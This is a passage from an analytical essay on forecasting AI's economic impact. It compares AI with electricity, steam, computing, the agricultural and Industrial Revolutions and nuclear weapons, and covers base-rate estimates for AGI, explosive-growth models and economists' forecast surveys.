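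McKinsey's 37%, which is based on what companies believe about AI's effect on their own profits, has not risen since the previous survey, although more firms use AI. There is no matching survey of factory owners from around 1900, but those who had only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor would have had trouble seeing any effect. The flat 37% is therefore consistent with the early stage of electrification, and equally consistent with a technology that never becomes very profitable for most of its users.

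Productivity is the hardest comparison to make because the AI figure is assumed rather than measured. The estimate for output per hour is exactly a quarter of the estimate for hours of use at both ends of the range, which amounts to assuming that AI makes each hour of use 25% more productive. Spread over the 21 months after ChatGPT's release, the gain would be 0.07% to 0.5% a year, more than steam added in any year before 1830 and less than computers added in the 1970s and 1980s. The computer figure also includes growth from firms' investment in equipment, whereas the AI figure counts only users' time.

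Business leaders may overestimate how much AI raises productivity, as the programmers did in METR's trial. In a survey of 750 corporate executives published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, the gains in labour productivity that executives perceived were larger than the measured ones (summarised in Best Practice AI, 2026). The measured gains were still positive, and were largest in finance and highly skilled services.

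### The price of a benchmark score

AI differs most from earlier technologies in how fast it gets cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest price at which any model could reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That price fell by a factor of about 13 each year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents.

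Roodman and Bye report how many times faster this fall is than the falls in other prices. Treating those multiples as ratios between compound rates gives the yearly falls below. The steam figures are based on the cost of a horsepower that Crafts reports for a Lancashire mill.

| Technology | Fall in price per year | Time to become ten times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| AI at a fixed benchmark score | 92% | 11 months |
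| DNA sequencing | 47% | 4 years |
| Computing power | 35% | 5 years |
| Lithium batteries | 13% | 16 years |
| Electricity, in the century to 1973 | 5% | 48 years |
| Steam power, 1830–1910 | 2% | 113 years |

A kilowatt-hour did the same work in 1973 as in 1900, but a benchmark score is not a unit of useful work, and Roodman and Bye warn against reading their numbers as exact. The price of a given performance level also falls faster when that level is new, at 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it and 4.7-fold a year two years later, possibly because competitors soon undercut the first company to offer it. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) adds that the analysis does not measure the average price of AI. Customers who always buy the newest model will not see their bills fall 13-fold. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article suspected that investors are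 subsidising users by covering AI companies' losses.

Another reader argued that the price of finished work, including retries and human checking, must be falling much more slowly. Suppose a task needs $1 of AI and $20 of an expert's time to check the result. If the price of AI falls 13-fold, the total falls by only 4%, from $21 to about $20.08. Cheaper AI will matter more if it makes new uses worthwhile, such as running a thousand attempts at a problem whose answer a computer can check.

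### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope

Baily and colleagues ask what kind of invention generative AI is, because the answer affects how long any rise in productivity growth would last. They compare three types:

- **The light bulb** made work safer and easier to see. Productivity grew faster while people were installing bulbs and then returned to its old rate of growth, at a permanently higher level.
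- **The dynamo** was a general-purpose technology. It kept improving and led to further inventions, such as new factory layouts, so its effect on growth lasted longer.
- **The microscope** was an invention in the method of invention. It made research itself more efficient, which can raise growth for as long as research continues.

We can't tell from early productivity figures whether AI is more like the light bulb, the dynamo or the microscope. Suppose productivity would grow by 1% a year without AI. If AI is like the light bulb, it adds a total of 5% over ten years. If it is like the dynamo, it produces three such gains in a row, and if it is like the microscope, it raises growth to 1.5% a year permanently. In all three cases, growth averages about 1.5% a year for the first ten years.

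| Productivity above its starting level after | 10 years | 30 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new technology | 10% | 35% | 64% |
| Light bulb | 16% | 42% | 73% |
| Dynamo | 16% | 56% | 90% |
| Microscope | 16% | 56% | 111% |

All three technologies look the same after ten years. Trials of particular uses don't help much to distinguish them either. In the studies that Baily and colleagues cite, call-centre workers became 14% more productive with AI and programmers finished a task about 56% faster, but a light bulb could also produce such one-time gains. Evidence about what AI leads people to invent is more useful.

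Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI has the characteristics of both a dynamo and a microscope. As evidence that it resembles the dynamo, they cite its spread among workers, continuing improvements in the models, and new products built on them, such as programming assistants and AI agents that can book a trip. Their case for improvement is strong, and the fall in prices since then supports it. Their case that firms are reorganising is weaker, because many of their examples are products and pilot projects, and few are firms that have rebuilt their work around AI.

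Like the microscope, AI has so far worked very well as a tool for discovery in a few fields. Whether it will do so in others seems to depend on how easily people can check the results. AI agents solved the famous problem on fluid flow in 2026, Stewart reports that AI has a growing role in mathematics papers, and METR guessed that AI caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. These examples all come from mathematics and AI research. But when Kapoor and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research and write it up, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the papers. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In medicine, even if AI helped researchers find possible drugs faster, those drugs would still need years of clinical trials.

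### Why slow early effects fit both views

Organisations have responded to AI much as they did to electricity and computers. Many firms and workers use AI, but most use it lightly, few companies see an effect on their profits, and the largest gains probably require new ways of working. Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI’s impact?*, calls AI "a rounding error in everyday life" and thinks the whole change could take a century. Unlike electricity and computers, however, AI reached most of its potential users within a few years, and its price is falling far faster than theirs did.

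None of this is strong evidence for either view, because people who expect rapid change generally expected it not by 2026 but once AI can replace workers, and the AI that firms have used since 2022 has mostly assisted workers. Suppose the chance of seeing only small economic effects by now was 95% if Narayanan and Kapoor are right and 85% if AI will replace most office workers soon after 2030. Someone who began with equal confidence in the two views should now be 53% confident in Narayanan and Kapoor's. Large effects by 2026 would have been much stronger evidence, lowering that confidence from 50% to 25%.

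The delay that matters most for this dispute runs from when AI can do most of a job unaided to when costs, output or employment in that line of work change substantially. Software is likely to provide the first good measurement, because more than 60% of computing and publishing firms already use AI, according to the Census figures, and computers can check much of the work. If software companies' costs and staffing change radically within two or three years of AI becoming able to do most programming jobs, the delays of steam and electricity will be a poor guide to AI in other office work. If those companies are still reorganising ten years later, hospitals, courts and power companies will probably take longer, since software faces fewer legal and physical obstacles than most industries.

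## Choosing among historical comparisons

Physicists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and the first atomic bomb exploded seven years later. Electricity took about 40 years to raise productivity on a large scale. A forecaster who models AI on the atomic bomb or on electricity has decided much of the forecast before looking at any evidence about AI.

Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, distinguishes two kinds of historical comparison for AI. General-purpose technologies such as electricity and the computer change economies, armies and politics, but gradually and unevenly, because many obstacles slow them down. A revolutionary technology would bring much deeper change, for which the closest precedents are the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming, and the Industrial Revolution. Garfinkel argues that AI is already becoming a general-purpose technology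 and would probably become a revolutionary one if it replaced human labour in most domains.

Choosing between the two comparisons therefore requires a forecast of how much labour AI will replace, and economic history can't supply that forecast.

### Farming and industry as jumps in growth

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, treats the arrival of farming and industry as jumps in the world economy's growth rate. He fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years, assuming that output grows at a steady rate until a faster way of growing takes over.

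| Way of growing | Output doubles every | Speed-up over the previous way | Doublings of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | – | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times | 9.2 by 2000 |

In this model, the doubling time of industrial output approaches 6.3 years. Output was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, which he attributed to the change from farming to industry being only half complete.

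If the next jump were as large as the earlier ones, world output would double every one to three weeks. In a version revised in May 2000, Hanson concluded that the world economy "will likely see" a very dramatic change of this kind within a century. A later version, quoted in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, has "could see" instead.

The weaker wording fits the evidence better. Hanson also fitted a second model, which has an extra stage between farming and industry, and it matched the data almost as well. In that model, the next doubling time could be anywhere from about three weeks to four years. The timing is even less certain. If industry had lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming did, the next jump would have come by 1996. And when Hanson fitted his preferred model only to data from before 1900, it predicted that output would grow 22-fold in the twentieth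 century, but output actually grew 37-fold.

The early data are also poor. Hanson's figures for output before modern times come from population estimates, and if the estimate for the year 1 is off by a factor of 1.5, that could change whether growth seems to have sped up before 1500. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, who had built a growth model of this kind, conceded that with such data we may learn no more from elaborate mathematics than from a verbal debate. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds it unclear whether forecasters should extend the acceleration of the distant past or the slow growth of recent decades.

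Some forecasts of continuous acceleration have already failed. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal mining and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 (Fisher and Severini, 2025, *Making AI Inevitable*). In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population, and their curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Hanson's model of separate jumps avoids this particular problem because growth stays steady between jumps.

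### Four ways to count two events

A forecaster can also estimate a base rate by counting the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Electricity doesn't belong in this count, because the Industrial Revolution is the only sharp bend in Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's graphs of world output and war-making capacity since 2000 BC. The base rate still depends on what the forecaster counts as an opportunity for a new revolution.

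The last row of the table uses an estimate from Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, which gave more weight to years with more technological progress.

| Opportunities counted | Calculation | Chance in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Years, over two million years | 2 in 200,000 decades | 0.001% |
| Years, since farming began | 2 in about 1,200 decades | 0.17% |
| Doublings of world output | 2 in 25.7 doublings, at 15 years each | 5% |
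| Technological progress | At most 1 in 130 a year | Up to 7% |

Changing the unit as well as the window moves the answer several thousandfold.

Counting years makes sense only if a revolution is as likely in any one decade as in any other. That is hard to believe, because only a few million people lived in 9000 BC and they had little to experiment with. Hanson suggests that the number of chances to discover a new way of growing might rise with the size of the economy, which supports counting by doublings or by progress. Even with the right unit, two events are too few to establish a rate, since two jumps in 25.7 doublings are compatible with anything from about 0.6% to 19% a decade. The world economy may also be growing more slowly than in Hanson's data. At 3% a year it would double every 23 years, which would lower the estimate from 5% to about 3% a decade.

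### Seventy years without AGI

Another approach is to set aside revolutions and count the attempts to build AGI. Researchers founded the field of AI in 1956 and have gone 70 years without success, if AGI means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for the same money or less.

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for such cases. One adds an imaginary success and an imaginary failure to the record, and takes the share of successes as the chance for the next attempt. After 70 failures, the chance for the next year is 1 in 72. The chance of ten more failures is

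71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81 ≈ 88%

so the chance of AGI within ten years is about 12%.

This calculation needs no knowledge of AI. The rule assigns a one-half chance of success to the first attempt. In 1956 it would have given a 91% chance of AGI within ten years when counting by year, or 99% when counting by month. These estimates are too optimistic for the start of an ambitious research project. After 70 years, the choice of unit hardly matters (12.5% with months, 12.3% with years), but the initial optimism still raises the estimate.

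Davidson kept Laplace's method but lowered the starting chance of success from 1 in 2 to 1 in *N*. After *n* years of failure, the chance of success within the next *k* years is *k*/(*N* + *n* + *k* − 1). The table applies this formula to the ten years from 2026.

| Starting chance per year | Where it comes from | Chance of AGI in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | Laplace's rule | 12% |
| 1 in 50 | Scientific fields with an ambitious goal, judged optimistically | 8% |
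| 1 in 170 | How often mathematicians settle well-known conjectures | 4% |
| 1 in 300 | The same scientific fields, judged cautiously | 2.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | The low end of Davidson's preferred range | 0.9% |

Davidson thought the scientific fields were the most relevant class, since AI researchers are explicitly trying to build AGI. His 11 successful efforts took a median of 75 years, but he lowered his estimate to 1 in 300 because he had picked successes. He thought the mathematical conjectures were the least relevant, although they had the best data.

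The forecaster also has to choose when to start counting and what counts as an attempt. Starting in 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, leaves only 26 failed years. With a starting chance of 1 in 50, this raises the chance of AGI within ten years from 8% to 12%. The definition of an attempt matters more. Davidson's central estimate of AGI by 2036 was 4% when he counted years, 8% when he counted researchers' working years, and 15% when he counted increases in computing power. The last two were higher because he expected staff and computing to grow so fast that many attempts would fall in the next few years. Weighing these versions together, he gave 8%, with plausible values from 1% to 18%.

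The failure to build AGI so far is weak evidence that it won't be built soon. Someone who started with a 1 in 300 chance per year would now be at 1 in 370. A forecaster who gives AGI a very low chance in the next decade must therefore have other evidence, or have assumed from the start that it would take centuries.

A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* called the framework useless because it is unclear what would count as a "first trial" of building AGI. That is a fair complaint about the precise numbers, but Davidson was trying to work out what someone should believe if they had been isolated since 1956 and knew only how much effort went into AI each year and that nobody had built AGI. This person would not know how good AI had become. In 2021, Davidson thought that leaving this out made his near-term figures too high, because AI was still far from AGI. AI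 now often completes software tasks that take people a day or more, so leaving it out may well make the figures too low.

### Explosive growth and bottlenecks

Economists also model why growth might jump, and Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) review the main models in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. In the most dramatic, AI automates both production and research. More output pays for more AI, which produces more ideas, which raise output again. If growth starts at 3% a year and its rate doubles whenever output doubles, the first doubling takes 17 years, the second 8 and the third 4, and output becomes infinite after 33 years. Real output can't become infinite, so such a model can hold only until something runs short. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who collected the arguments in 2024, gave about even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if developers build AI that can broadly substitute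 for human labour.

The standard objection is that something will run short early. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argue that an economy needs many tasks that complement each other, so the tasks that are hardest to improve hold back the rest. In the extreme case, the economy needs every task in fixed proportions. If AI does some of the work for free and everyone moves to the remaining work, output rises as follows:

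| Share of work that AI takes over | Total rise in output | Growth per year if this takes 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.5-fold | 4.7% |
| 90% | 10-fold | 12% |
| 99% | 100-fold | 26% |

If AI automates 60% of the work, the economy has a long boom that then ends, while at 99% it grows at a rate no large country has ever sustained. The two schools may therefore agree about most of the economy and disagree about the last tenth of the work. Both the first row and the last meet Garfinkel's condition that AI replaces labour in "most domains".

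Fixed proportions exaggerate the problem, since people can buy less of whatever stays expensive. Hanson's curves include an estimate of how far each new mode of growth replaced the old one. The change to farming was sharp because farming competed with hunting for land and workers, while the change to industry was slow because industry and farming helped each other. By that logic, AI would transform growth suddenly if it could run farms, factories and laboratories without people, and slowly if it still needed people. Crafts gives a reason to think the gains may take time even if AI is comparable to the Industrial Revolution. In his view, the essence of that revolution was a new method of invention, and productivity did not rise rapidly in the short run.

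### Economists' forecasts for rapid AI progress

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public to forecast American economic growth. Respondents also forecast growth assuming "rapid" progress, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Economists gave this scenario an average probability of 14%.

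| Median forecast of yearly growth | Five years to 2030 | The same, if progress is rapid | Five years to 2050 | The same, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI industry and policy | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

An economy growing 3.5% a year doubles in 20 years, while Hanson's next economy would double in about two weeks. The economists cited past growth rates, slow adoption and the record of general-purpose technologies to explain their forecasts. They thus applied the lessons of electricity to AI that nearly meets Garfinkel's condition for a revolutionary technology.

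They may be right if bottlenecks are severe. But one extra percentage point of growth for 20 years raises output by only 22%, the same gain as when AI takes over 18% of the work in the fixed-proportions example. So the median economist seems to expect people to keep doing most work for decades after AI can do it. Many economists were unsure, since their typical 80% interval for growth around 2050 ran from 1% to 7%.

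Karger and colleagues then measured why the economists' forecasts for 2030 were so spread out.

| Source of the spread | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth, given the pace of AI progress | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth, given the pace of AI progress | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about the pace of AI progress | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about the pace of AI progress | 0.3% |

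About 98% (16.1 ÷ 16.4) of the disagreement between economists concerned AI's economic effects, and 2% concerned AI progress. This contradicts Cunningham's earlier conclusion that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics."

The 98% figure describes this group of economists well, but it doesn't settle what divides economists from the leaders of AI companies. Rapid progress raised the economists' median growth forecast for 2030 by less than one percentage point, so disagreement about whether it will happen could hardly have affected their forecasts. The same disagreement would matter a great deal among people who expect rapid progress to bring 30% growth. The analysis also capped growth at 10% a year, so it can't distinguish a strong boom from an explosion. And as Karger and colleagues acknowledge, two economists who both imagined "rapid" progress may have had different AI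 in mind.

### Judging an analogy by its causes

Philosophers have proposed tests for arguments by analogy. Mary Hesse sorted the features of two cases into those they share, those that differ and those not yet known to be either. She also required that, in the familiar case, the shared features be causally linked to the predicted outcome. Paul Bartha adds that the argument fails if the new case lacks something that was critical to that outcome. So each claim drawn from an analogy needs its own test, since a technology can resemble AI in what caused one outcome and differ in what caused another.

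The need to reorganise work is the only cause of electricity's delayed productivity gains that clearly applies to AI, and that need would shrink if AI replaced workers outright. The analogy is therefore decent support for a delay in the effects of present AI, but weak support for a delay after AI can do whole jobs.

Discussions of AI's danger and international control usually compare it to nuclear weapons. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear weapons. According to these works, AI and nuclear technology both came from scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, affect the balance of power and could do harm on a global scale. The works also note that AI differs from nuclear technology because it is mostly software, private companies lead its development, it has far more uses, and no event like the bombing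 of Hiroshima has made governments agree about its risks.

| Lesson from nuclear history | What caused the outcome | Whether AI shares the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors can monitor a dangerous technology | Uranium and plutonium are physical, scarce and detectable | Partly for advanced chips, which are scarce but not radioactive; not for trained models, which people can copy |
| Rivals reject a plan that preserves one country's lead | The Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control, as an attempt to keep American dominance | Yes, wherever one country is ahead |
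| Secrecy buys little time | Spies passed on the ideas behind the bomb | Probably, since ideas about AI can leak in the same way |

The lesson about rivals applies best to AI, because it depends on how governments treat each other and hardly at all on physics. People most often borrow the lesson about inspectors, when they propose an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, but that lesson applies only to hardware.

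Hatz argues that comparing AI to nuclear weapons is useful even where the two technologies differ, because it gives analysts a vocabulary for deterrence, shows them what won't work, and makes bold proposals easier to discuss. Those are good reasons to study nuclear history, but they don't make it a guide to dates or probabilities. Governments seriously considered international control in 1946, which shows that such a plan is thinkable, but nuclear history is a single case and gives little idea of how likely one is to succeed.

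*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) recommends comparing AI with nuclear technology for risk, the Industrial Revolution for economic change, and fifty years of computing for continuity. This is sensible as long as forecasters use each comparison only for its own purpose. A forecaster who combines the speed of the atomic bomb's development with the economic effect of the Industrial Revolution is making a new claim that neither case supports.

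### Whether comparisons mislead people who decide

Matthijs Maas lists 55 comparisons for AI in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, including a brain, an alien, a parrot, a slave, a pollutant, a forklift for the mind and the new electricity. Most suggest what kind of problem AI is, and therefore who should deal with it, but few imply any date for transformative AI. If AI is a product, for instance, consumer-safety law seems to fit, but it doesn't address dangers that arise while a company is still developing a model.

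Experiments show that such suggestions have some effect. In a 2011 study that Maas describes, participants who read about crime as a "beast" were more likely to recommend tougher policing than those who read about it as a "virus". But most of the second group also preferred policing, so the metaphor seems to have changed only some participants' recommendations. The study doesn't show which group chose the better policy.

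Evidence from real decisions is stronger but less tidy. In the 1950s, Soviet philosophers rejected the comparison of people with machines as bourgeois pseudoscience. According to Maas, this helped steer Soviet researchers away from human-like AI, and the Academy of Sciences did not recognise the field's name until 1987.

The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied how American officials argued about Vietnam in 1965. Many of them compared it with Korea, where American troops had pushed back a communist invasion from the north. The comparison made intervention look promising. George Ball, a senior diplomat, listed important differences from Korea, such as South Vietnam's much weaker government, and pointed to France's defeat in Vietnam in 1954, but his colleagues kept to the Korean comparison.

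In 1976, American officials remembered the pandemic of 1918 and had more than 40 million people vaccinated against a swine flu epidemic that never came. Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught history to officials at Harvard, discuss this case. They advised officials to write down the similarities and differences between a past case and the present one before letting it guide them, which is close to Hesse's first step.

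Historians study these episodes because they ended badly, so the episodes can't show how often analogies mislead. An analogy helped in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when Robert Kennedy compared a surprise air strike on Cuba with Pearl Harbor and helped turn his colleagues towards a safer course. Still, Ball's experience suggests that a list of differences may not be enough once people have settled on a comparison, so forecasters would do better to make the list before they choose one.

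### A dispute about history

Fisher and Severini argue that the debate over whether AGI will transform society is more about history and technological change than about AI itself. They call the two camps "transformationalists" and "skeptics", and trace the division to three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead people can sensibly predict, and what path technology follows over the long run.

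The inventor Ray Kurzweil answers the third question with a law. He says that improvement in any one technology speeds up and then levels off, but a faster-improving technology always replaces it, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating, and humans will merge with AI in the mid-2040s. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the more modest claim that a transformation is likely if present trends continue and superhuman AI proves feasible, and he guarantees neither condition. Fisher and Severini think anyone who calls the transformation inevitable bears a heavy burden of proof, and fewer objections apply to Bostrom's claim.

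Two findings give this argument some support. Economists who imagined the same AI progress still expected different growth, and sceptics and concerned participants in the 2023 study disagreed about how quickly the world usually changes. But beliefs about AI and history are hard to separate. For example, someone who expects AI to do 99% of all work has a technical reason to compare it to the Industrial Revolution rather than to electricity.

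Forecasters can make this choice explicit by stating how much weight they give each comparison. Two people might agree that transformative AI has a 5% chance of arriving by 2040 if AI resembles electricity and a 60% chance if it resembles the Industrial Revolution. If one gives the Industrial Revolution a weight of 10% and the other gives it 80%, with the rest on electricity, their forecasts are 10.5% and 49%. The whole difference comes from the weights, so they can then argue about what evidence should change them, such as how much of a job people still have to do once AI can do most of it.
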